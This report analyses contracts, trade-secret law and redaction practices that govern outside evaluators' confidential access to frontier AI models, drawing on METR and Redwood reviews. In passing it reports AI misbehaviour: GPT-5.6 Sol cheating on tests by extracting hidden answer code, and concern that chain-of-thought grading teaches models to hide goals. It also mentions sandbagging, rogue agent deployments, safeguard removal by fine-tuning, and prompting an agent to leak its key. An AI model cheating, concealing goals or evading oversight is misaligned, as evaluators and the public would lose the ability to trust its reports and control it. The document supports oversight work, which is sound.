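# Legal mechanisms for giving outside evaluators confidential access to frontier AI models

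## What developers keep secret, what evaluators need to see, and how to judge access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The developer, the company that trains and owns the model, usually tests it for dangerous abilities before release and publishes some of the results. Outside evaluators are people or organizations that the developer does not employ, such as nonprofits, universities and government institutes. They check the developer's work by testing the model themselves or reviewing how the developer manages its risks.

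Much of what evaluators need is confidential, including unreleased models, training records, internal logs, and the developer's own test results. Several legal mechanisms let a developer share this material with an evaluator without making it public. Most often the two sides sign a private contract. A developer can also host evaluators in its own offices, work with a government testing institute, or run the test inside hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other. In older industries, and recently in AI, some statutes require companies to open their records to an auditor or regulator.

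### A safety claim with a number missing

An episode at OpenAI illustrates the conflict that these mechanisms have to settle. Many current models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that precedes the answer and is often hidden from ordinary users. Developers read it for signs that a model is cheating or pursuing goals it should not have. This works only if training has not taught the model to keep those signs out of its chain of thought. Developers therefore try to keep the text from the grader used in reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt at a task to shape the model's later behavior. OpenAI discovered that it had mistakenly let the grader read the chain of thought during part of this training for several recent models. It investigated, concluded that serious damage was unlikely, and sent a draft of its findings to the AI safety group Redwood Research.

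Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed. The grader's scores had barely depended on whether it saw the chain of thought, and OpenAI's measure of how easily people can monitor that text had stayed roughly flat. Redwood estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry. The rest depends on how much bad training signal the model received. Suppose the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only there. The faulty grader handled 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the bad signal would affect 1.5 attempts in every 100,000. (The review mistakenly gives 1.5 in 10,000.) Whether that could teach a model to keep quiet about its goals depends on the total number of attempts. Redwood thought the run might be so large that even this small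 fraction exceeded the training in almost all published experiments on the subject.

OpenAI knows the total but left it out of the post because the scale of its reinforcement learning is commercially sensitive, so Redwood could only guess. OpenAI edited the post to answer Redwood's most important questions and offered a partial substitute for the missing figure, reporting that in all but one of its own experiments on graded chains of thought, more samples were affected than in any of the released models. Such a comparison gives outsiders some evidence without revealing the number. It did not settle the matter, because the experiments did not measure whether models stay silent about bad goals. Its value also depends on how far the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood found the post reasonable for a reader who assumes the best of OpenAI, but not at all convincing for one who assumes that OpenAI selects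 its evidence.

The problem will come up again. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake, accidentally training against the model's chain of thought, in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

### Why the number counts as a trade secret

The US definition of a trade secret is in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), as amended by the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Almost any technical or business information qualifies if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, the definition referred to what "the public" knew or could find out, rather than what those people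 did. Marking information "confidential" does not settle whether it qualifies. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, begins with whether the information is actually secret.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three similar tests: the information is not generally known among people who deal with such information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The size of a reinforcement learning run easily passes the tests in either law, since rivals deciding how much to spend on their own training would like to know it.

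Reasonable steps to protect a trade secret need not succeed. Winston & Strawn, a law firm, describes a European case in which password logins and a limited circle of people were enough despite a security breach. A company is in more danger if it was careless. In *Rockwell v Dev I*, a US case, a federal judge threw out the manufacturer's claim because its precautions had been too weak for it to have any trade secrets. An appeals court revived the claim, but no company wants to depend on that. If a developer lets a friendly evaluator read its training logs with no paperwork, the evaluator may disclose what it read, and someone who later steals the logs may argue in court that the developer never guarded them properly.

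An owner who reveals a trade secret "in confidence" does not lose it, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974). In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the court said that an owner who discloses a secret to the public, or to people with no duty of confidentiality, loses the property right. Trade secrecy therefore explains why a developer wants a signed confidentiality agreement before it opens its logs, but not why it would refuse to open them. A refusal has to rest on the fear that someone will break the agreement. That fear is reasonable, because no court can make public information secret again. The European Union gives this as its reason for wanting fast emergency orders against leaks.

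A duty of confidence can also restrict conduct that trade-secret statutes allow. Reverse engineering is not an improper means of learning a secret under the United States Code, and the EU directive permits it for a lawfully acquired product unless a contract forbids it. An evaluator who works out a model's size from its answers may therefore have broken no trade-secret law. This is one reason the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient of confidential information promises not to reveal it, matters so much. The directive also treats access required by law, such as for a statutory audit, as lawful, but it leaves the auditor's duty of confidentiality in place.

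### What can leak, and in which direction

Developers worry about four different leaks, and a precaution against one may do nothing about the others.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters and monitoring that the developer puts around its own service, so a theft endangers the public as well as the owner. A leak of the weights is probably the worst kind, but it is also the easiest to prevent when designing access, since evaluators can do nearly all their work while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

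Methods are harder to protect because testing itself can reveal them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of log-probabilities, a model's estimates of how likely each possible next piece of text is. Someone who sees enough of them can infer details of the model's size and architecture.

Developers also keep security weaknesses secret, such as a wording that gets past a filter or the threshold at which a filter reacts. An attacker can use these immediately. Unlike a training method, which may stay valuable for years, a weakness becomes less dangerous once the developer fixes it, so delaying publication is often enough to protect everyone.

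The fourth leak is know-how. An evaluator might spend a month with one developer, get a sense of which techniques work, and start at a rival the next month. Because no file has moved, a breach would be very hard to prove. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests vetting and contractual cooling-off periods. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a developer's own employees may be the bigger risk, because rivals regularly recruit them. That is a fair point, but an evaluator may visit several competitors in a year, which an employee rarely does.

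Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that learns the questions can train the model to answer them without fixing the underlying fault, which makes the test useless for that model and perhaps for its successors. Ordinary remote testing creates this risk because it sends the questions to the developer's servers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want test environments in which the developer can neither watch nor influence the tests.

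### Levels of access

The usual vocabulary comes from software testing, and Casper and colleagues adapted it to AI. The questions in the table are illustrations.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Does the model write working attack code when someone asks in any of these 500 ways? | Does some phrase that nobody has tried switch the safeguards off? |
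| Grey-box | Also sees some internals, such as log-probabilities | How likely is a dangerous answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples? | What does an attack find when the model's own gradients guide it? |
| White-box | Sees and works with all internals, including weights | Does the model keep an internal record of the user's politics? | Did a grader read the chain of thought during training? |
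| Outside-the-box | Training details, source code, logs, documents and staff | How many training attempts did the faulty grader score? | Does the finished model resist a new attack? |

Gradients show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output. Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds, not a deeper level of them, so an evaluator can have extensive access of either sort without the other. In the OpenAI case, Redwood needed a single outside-the-box fact that it could not have learned from the weights.

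Papers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the evaluator's own examples, as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues list fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues include the model's raw output scores in a package they call black-box, but Charnock and colleagues class those as grey-box too. Black-box access also varies in how much it includes. A customer with an ordinary account has black-box access. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, also worked through a remote interface when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had the final model, the raw chain of thought and a reduced-safeguard model, which is a version without some of its protections, used to measure the most the model can do (METR, 2026). A report's list of what the evaluator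 had is therefore more informative than its label for the access.

### The argument over black-box audits

In 2024, outside audits of leading models were mostly black-box, and Casper and colleagues gave the first full explanation of why black-box access is not enough. They argue that a language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a finite set of queries can prove that a fault exists but can't rule out faults without further assumptions. Evaluators have to guess which inputs matter, and they miss hidden triggers and the odd-looking strings that defeat safeguards.

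Deeper access helps evaluators find flaws. With gradients, an evaluator can calculate which changes would weaken a safeguard. Researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on open models, then transferred them to the closed ones. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training and reveal abilities that the training hid but did not remove. The developer's documents let an evaluator trace a flaw to the decision behind it.

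The paper's case for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is weaker. Its example is sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user. Black-box tests can only collect conversations in which the model did not pander. The paper argues that it would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internals whether the user was conservative or liberal, because this would suggest that the model cannot tailor its answers to the user's politics. That may be right, but a classifier that finds nothing may just be a poor one, and the paper concedes that thorough analysis of large models remains an open challenge. This weakness does not affect the paper's arguments from attacks, fine-tuning and documents.

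*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence of how the system behaves, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. This is consistent with the position of Casper's group, since the minimum may still be too little. Google made a stronger case for black-box testing in 2021, while lobbying on the EU AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to source code, and gave input-output testing as an example. Casper's group calls that claim unsubstantiated.

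The serious objection to deeper access is the security risk, which Charnock and colleagues describe in some detail, although they favor more access. Activations (the model's internal signals) and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of a model. Fine-tuning work leaves a record of how to remove safeguards. A malicious evaluator could use a model with reduced safeguards in a real cyberattack. Developers must also find staff to supervise the access, often in the busy weeks before a release.

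Much of the objection no longer applies if evaluators can use the weights without copying them. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run whatever analyses they like on a model that never leaves the developer's servers. In their comparison of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the model, which no audit needs. Evaluators could also write their tests against a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. Some outputs still reveal the weights indirectly, so someone has to vet unusual requests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that building an interface both flexible enough for a real audit and safe against reconstruction of the weights is still a research problem.

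### Matching depth to risk

Hardly anyone wants a white-box audit of every minor update. Two proposals from January 2026 address how much access evaluators should have at each level of risk.

Charnock and colleagues divide access into access to the model, information about the model, and time for the evaluation, because more of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. For example, a full description of the training data will not reveal a hidden trigger that only white-box methods can find, and an evaluator with four days would not have time to read the description. Their Access Level 1 consists of basic information and black-box access, including access to reduced-safeguard versions and the chain of thought. It suits minor updates and low-risk models. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own tests, for models that are markedly more capable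 than the last. Level 3 adds full access to the model's internals and complete internal reports, for a major jump in ability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation's result.

All three levels assume that evaluators get at least 20 business days, the period that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. The group judged that developers could clearly provide Level 2 access. It knew of no outside evaluator who had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

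Brundage and colleagues instead grade how sure a reader can be of an audit's conclusion about a whole company. At the first of their four AI Assurance Levels, a team spends a few weeks with remote access and mostly accepts the company's statements, for perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. The second takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors get grey-box access, interview staff, read internal safety documents and rerun a sample of the developer's tests, so they can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but would probably still miss deliberate fraud. They would expect to catch most concealment only at the third level, which gives them white-box access over several years and authority to examine anything. The fourth assumes that the developer is actively trying to deceive them. The group recommended the first level for all frontier developers and, soon, the second for the leading ones.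 The second level includes samples of training logs and records of how the company allocates its computing power, which is where Redwood's missing number would be.

Both schemes are partly circular, because they tie the depth of access to the risk people expect before the audit, and shallow access can make a risk look small. Tying depth to the strength of the developer's claim would avoid this. A company that says its model *cannot* do something should give evaluators more access than one that says its testers did not see it happen.

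### Five questions for any arrangement

Frameworks like these help people plan an audit. Someone reviewing a finished report or a draft contract can learn a lot by asking five questions about access.

| Question | Sign of strong access | Sign of weak access |
|---|---|---|
| What could the evaluator see? | Everything that bears on the claim, with a stated reason for each refusal | The public product and the developer's summary of its own tests |
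| For how long? | At least 20 business days, and a return visit after major changes | A few days before a fixed release date |
| What could it publish? | Its conclusions, favorable or not, with visible cuts of agreed kinds | Whatever the developer approves |
| What changed as a result? | A repair, a delay or a corrected claim that outsiders can confirm | A line of thanks in the release notes |
| Who can withdraw the access? | Neither side alone, except on grounds set in advance | The developer, at any time and without a reason |

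A small amount of the right information can help evaluators a lot. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the checklist made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, although METR was relying on OpenAI's own answers. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

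Publication terms need the closest reading, because an informal understanding can differ from the contract. METR and OpenAI understood informally that OpenAI would review the GPT-5.6 Sol report only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. Yet OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. For the earlier GPT-5 report, METR's Lucas Sato listed the kinds of material removed, including the wording of the checklist and some longer extracts of reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. Such a list places almost no burden on the developer and lets readers know what kinds of material are missing.

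An invented case shows how to apply these questions together. A developer called Arden claims that its new model cannot break into a well-defended company network by itself, and that no grader ever read the model's chain of thought in training. Arden hires an evaluator called Marlow. For 15 business days, Marlow gets remote access to the final model, a model with reduced safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. Marlow also gets written answers to 30 questions about training. The contract lets Arden remove "confidential information" from the report but does not define the term, and either side may cancel on a day's notice. Arden has already announced that it will release the model two days after Marlow's access ends.

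Marlow's access suits the first claim fairly well, since the reduced-safeguard model shows roughly what an attacker could get out of the system. For the second claim, Marlow has only Arden's written assurance. Fifteen days is enough time to run existing tests but not to build new ones for an unfamiliar model. "Confidential information" is undefined and could cover any finding that rests on the reduced-safeguard model. The redaction right, meant for removing specified kinds of information, therefore works as a publication veto, a right to stop the report altogether. Two days leaves no time to fix anything Marlow finds, so the findings can change only the next model. Arden can also cancel on the same day that results turn bad.

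If the report appears, Marlow can honestly write that it did not see the model break into a defended network in three weeks of remote testing. It should not write that the model cannot do so, and it can report only what Arden told it about the chain of thought. Three changes to the contract would help more than another month of testing: a definition of what Arden may cut, a promise to mark each cut, and access to the training logs for an afternoon on Arden's premises.

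## Drafting the agreement between a developer and an evaluator

Outsiders rarely get to read a contract like Arden's. OpenAI's agreements with evaluators make their own terms confidential. Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes excerpts from the company's agreements, and from METR's reports, which describe the terms METR works under.

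METR began as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and ran early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude. Some people took it for an auditor, but *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR never meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Whether METR would do more to support outside oversight depended partly on whether companies gave it the necessary access. An auditor needs terms that a company can't change when it dislikes the result, and how close a voluntary contract comes to providing them depends on its clauses.

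### Scope, models and data

The parties first negotiate what question the evaluator will answer. The developer wants a narrow question because its staff have to supervise the work and an open-ended inquiry could produce findings it didn't expect, while the evaluator wants the freedom to follow up on what it finds.

OpenAI hires outsiders for three kinds of work. Some evaluators use their own methods to measure an ability such as hacking. Others review how OpenAI ran its tests. Subject experts try the model on tasks in their field and fill in a survey. Reviewing methods makes sense when the evaluator cannot run the test itself. For gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible and had evaluators criticize the procedure over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response and explained why it rejected some of the advice.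 The reviewers still had to trust OpenAI to run the experiment properly.

The right to ask follow-up questions may be more useful to an evaluator than any list of documents. In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also filled in an assurance checklist like the one METR had used with OpenAI, and indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If the contract had only let METR comment on the draft, the original claim would probably have remained.

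The contract should also name the exact versions of the model that the evaluator gets. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators a model intended for the public, with deeper access when the evaluation needs it. For GPT-5, it supplied early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, some of its own test results and, for several organizations, the raw chain of thought. Where necessary, it also agreed not to store what the evaluators sent and received (zero data retention), which helps keep test questions secret.

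Even with the right version, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the developer gets better results from the same model. METR's checklist asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company, and that the model had not deliberately done badly in tests during training. METR then got permission to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. It completed only one interview before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistencies. An evaluator could ask the developer to give such answers as warranties, which are factual statements in a contract that carry legal consequences if they are false.

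METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why an evaluator may need the developer's own data. METR measures a software task by how long it takes a person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR trusted neither figure. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. In return for sharing data, OpenAI had the right to block some of METR's conclusions.

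A contract can also provide for evaluating a company rather than a single model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. Because METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically, it did not have to finish before a model's release, a deadline that is one of the worst constraints on remote testing.

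### Security duties

A developer wants the evaluator to guard the developer's secrets as carefully as the developer does, while the evaluator wants rules that a small organization can follow without being kept from its work. METR (2026) published an outline of its own rules in February, which is a fair guide to what a developer can ask for.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which company made it, and only they can see the model's outputs. They use an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows what it refers to. New staff practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that meeting titles on room displays and bets on prediction markets can leak information. It also warns them not to confirm that METR *lacks* access to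 something, since a few such denials let a listener work out what it does have access to. The technical controls include phishing-resistant logins, approved devices and central logging. These controls contributed to METR's SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside firm checks whether an organization's controls are well designed on a particular date. A developer with more at stake could ask for Type II, which tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

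Under one of METR's rules, staff may not comment on developers based on non-public information, and outside official communications they should avoid sweeping judgments, such as that a certain company has nothing close to a given capability. The rule is reasonable, but it limits what the public can learn from the people who know most about a company.

In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app in front of the agents had a fault that silently disabled its login. An attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal its access key, then used up about $600,000 worth of credits for public models over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own work involves heavy usage and many strange errors, and because the developer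 had donated the credits, so no bill arrived. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. At the time, METR was accidentally exposing a database query tool through its public transcript viewer. A bug in the tool could have revealed unpublished results, and the database held some outputs from sensitive models that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything private. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

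METR believes that nobody read sensitive information in either incident. But in May, three months after METR had described its information barriers, sensitive data still ended up somewhere a barrier should have kept it out of. A stricter confidentiality promise would not have helped in either case. More useful terms would give access keys an expiry date and a spending limit, keep the developer's material off personal machines, set a date for deleting it, and require prompt notice of any incident. METR did alert the developer whose key the attacker stole in March.

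### What counts as confidential

OpenAI defines confidential information very broadly. The definition covers the terms of the agreement, the evaluator's own work product, and everything the evaluator learns on the job about OpenAI's business and technology. It also covers the outputs of unreleased models and any work the evaluator did with those models.

A model counts as unreleased if it is not available to the general public on the date the evaluator proposes to publish, so launching it takes many results out of that category. But the definition includes separate versions and snapshots, and developers don't normally release the version with reduced safeguards. Results from that version, which best show the limits of what the model can do, may therefore remain confidential after the launch unless OpenAI agrees to their publication.

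Under another, milder excerpt from OpenAI, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure and does not apply to published research results from the public version of a model or to anything the evaluator developed independently. But trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. This exception removes much of the benefit of the two-year limit, because details of how a company trains its models will often qualify.

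An evaluator should ask for a closed list of confidential subjects instead of a definition that begins with "any information". Developers can write such a list. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training. When METR examined the redactions in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, it agreed that all of them fit these two reasons. The contract can also say that a conclusion about risk is never confidential, even if some of the evidence for it is.

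### Review before publication

OpenAI reviews and approves its evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It has good reason for both checks, since one careless sentence can reveal a training method and evaluators make mistakes. But whether a test demonstrates a dangerous ability is also a factual question, so a developer with the right to approve facts can end up approving the findings too. The evaluator's best position is probably to treat factual corrections as advice and let the developer require only the removal of confidential material, within a fixed number of days.

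The Frontier Risk Report came close to this. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could use. METR then wrote the public report, which it could publish without the companies' approval. The companies received a draft one week before publication, and METR made small edits in response to their comments.

Other engagements gave the developer more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under newer terms, as part of an assessment with much deeper access to the company.

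| METR's engagement | Access given | Veto | Redaction right | Disclosure of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Review under a mutual NDA, which METR understood informally to cover only confidentiality | Through the same review; Anthropic changed nothing | METR could comment on cuts to Anthropic's own report without revealing their content |
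| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Best internal models at four companies, raw chains of thought, non-public information | None, but a company could leave silently | Any non-public information about the company | METR noted only the cuts it thought highly relevant to its conclusions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final and reduced-safeguard models, raw chain of thought, written answers | Yes, for conclusions that depended on non-public information | Through approval by OpenAI's legal and communications teams | METR disclosed the approval and said that it changed no conclusions |
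| Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 20, 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Yes | Any part of the review | Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic made no redactions |
| Anthropic's section on automated R&D, November 5, 2026 | Private Risk Report and extensive other non-public data | None | Any non-public information | METR could disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |

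Terms have improved for METR since 2025, but not steadily. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation gave the developer more control than the Frontier Risk Report did, even though it came later. The role of OpenAI's communications team is hard to justify on grounds of secrecy, because its job is to look after the company's image. A lawyer or an engineer can tell whether a sentence gives away a trade secret.

METR's published reviews contain no example of a developer using a veto, but this is weak evidence that vetoes go unused, because a vetoed review would not be among them. The fact that some of the published reviews are unflattering is more informative. In May 2026, METR wrote that a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and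 counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had come in since the model's release.

Reviewing a draft can improve a report, but it can also mean that readers see a stronger argument than the developer produced alone. An early version of METR's October 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's sabotage report. The published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems by then. In 2026, METR began to publish two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one of the revision. For the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR recommended that readers use its review of the original. A contract can protect this practice by giving the evaluator the right to describe the first draft.

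### Does disclosing a redaction make up for it?

METR puts a statement at the top of its recent risk reports, usually saying that, except where noted, the company redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report and for an August 2026 investigation on OpenAI's premises, whose statement beSpacific (2026) reproduced. A hasty reader could miss that this wording allows other redactions to go unmarked. Companies removed several interesting details that supported the Frontier Risk Report's main claims, and METR did not mark these cuts because it did not consider them relevant enough to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment.

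On October 14, 2026, METR published general terms for its work with companies. For the November review, these terms gave METR the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Previously, METR needed the company's permission to tell readers this. The change mattered because Anthropic still had a broad right to redact. Nearly all the evidence in a high-access assessment is non-public, so a developer could in principle remove almost everything except the conclusions.

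Commentator Markus Brinsa describes one such case in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than twofold. It was less certain in the private report, where it gave a central estimate slightly under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public thus learned that Anthropic's wording had made the result sound more reassuring than it was. Brinsa complains that readers got METR's verdict without most of the evidence.

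Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, makes the best case for taking that complaint seriously in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for anyone to rely on an evaluator's judgment. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control, and the companies' claims are too vague to verify. Readers will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but they should not also have to trust evaluators to answer hard scientific questions correctly. Cotra therefore concludes that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can.

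Cotra expects three benefits from public disclosure, and a redaction notice provides almost none of them. Companies find it hard to share details with competitors privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public, and a notice that a monitoring method exists doesn't give them enough detail to copy it. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less than its employees from moving fast, can't assess the redacted evidence. The public also can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, because the evaluator decides whether a redaction was "important to our conclusions."

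Disclosing redactions still keeps readers from mistaking a partial account for a complete one, and it makes unnecessary cuts embarrassing. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in its sabotage report. METR found them reasonable on balance but recommended that Anthropic summarize what it had removed about the differences in capability between its models, and the final report included more on this. Some information should stay secret, and Cotra accepts that redactions to protect intellectual property will keep evaluators from publishing everything. METR withheld some of its own material, including the prompts it had used, from the report on its August investigation at OpenAI.

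A redaction notice protects readers from being misled but does not replace the redacted evidence. A contract can partly make up for the loss by requiring the developer to supply a substitute for each important redaction. The substitute could be a range, a comparison like the one OpenAI published in place of the size of its training run, or at least a statement of whether the missing evidence makes the risk look higher or lower.

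### Payment and conflicts of interest

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators in money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result. Developers prefer paid work partly because it lets them specify what they will receive and when. An evaluator that accepts payment should ask for a fixed fee, due whether or not the developer likes the report, and for the right to disclose the amount.

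METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. It acknowledges that it accepts a large amount of free model use. The $600,000 of credits that one thief used in three weeks gives an idea of how much such access can be worth. Unlike most evaluators, METR can afford to turn down fees because other donors support it. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over six months.

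Refusing fees also leaves the most important conflict of interest in place. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially, but an evaluator of frontier models always depends on developers for access. METR said that its need for good relations with developers influenced the design of its Frontier Risk Report project and made it slower to object to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A contract can reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access for several evaluations in advance, so that a harsh report does not put the next evaluation at risk.

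### Liability and compelled disclosure

Each side wants the other to bear the cost of a leak. The developer may ask for unlimited damages and the right to a fast court order. But a nonprofit could never pay what a frontier training method is worth, so unlimited liability would mainly scare off small evaluators. A cap tied to the evaluator's insurance, with an exception for deliberate breaches, is more realistic. The contract should also state who pays for stolen credits, and who pays if a model under test attacks someone else's computers. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR found no evidence of such an attack. In return, the evaluator needs the developer to promise not to sue it or close its accounts for agreed testing, a protection that researchers without a contract lack.

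A court may order an evaluator to disclose what it knows, for example in a lawsuit against the developer. One of the OpenAI excerpts allows disclosures required by law or court order if the evaluator makes diligent efforts to limit them, seeks confidential treatment or a protective order (a court's instruction restricting who may see the material), and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. These conditions are sensible for a subpoena in an ordinary lawsuit, but the evaluator may be unable to meet them if investigators forbid it to tell the company about the request, so it should add "where the law permits". It should also ask the developer to pay its legal costs, since it would be fighting the subpoena largely for the developer's benefit.

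Voluntary testimony needs its own clause. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about incidents involving AI agents. An exception for court orders does not cover a witness who accepts an invitation to testify, and requiring written approval before any disclosure could let a developer edit testimony to a legislature. The contract could let the evaluator answer legislators and regulators confidentially and notify the developer afterward.

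### Whistleblowing

US law already gives an evaluator's staff some protection if they report wrongdoing. Under 18 U.S.C. §1833(b), added by the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, individuals are not liable under federal or state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. An employer must give notice of this immunity in its confidentiality agreements with employees and with individual contractors and consultants. If it doesn't, it cannot recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from a person it did not notify.

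The immunity has large gaps for AI evaluators. It covers reports of suspected legal violations, but a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or to another developer whose model may have the same fault. It applies to "an individual", which may exclude the organization that signed the contract. It also refers to liability under trade-secret law, so a developer might still try to sue for breach of the NDA. A good clause would extend the protection to the organization, rule out contract claims over the same disclosures, and let the evaluator report a serious danger to a named government agency even if nobody has broken the law. Such a report is less risky for developers than a public disclosure, because the contract can name an agency that already handles secrets.

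Evaluators can also ask whether anyone inside the company has raised concerns. When METR asked Anthropic this in 2025, the company replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the sabotage report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

### Ending the agreement

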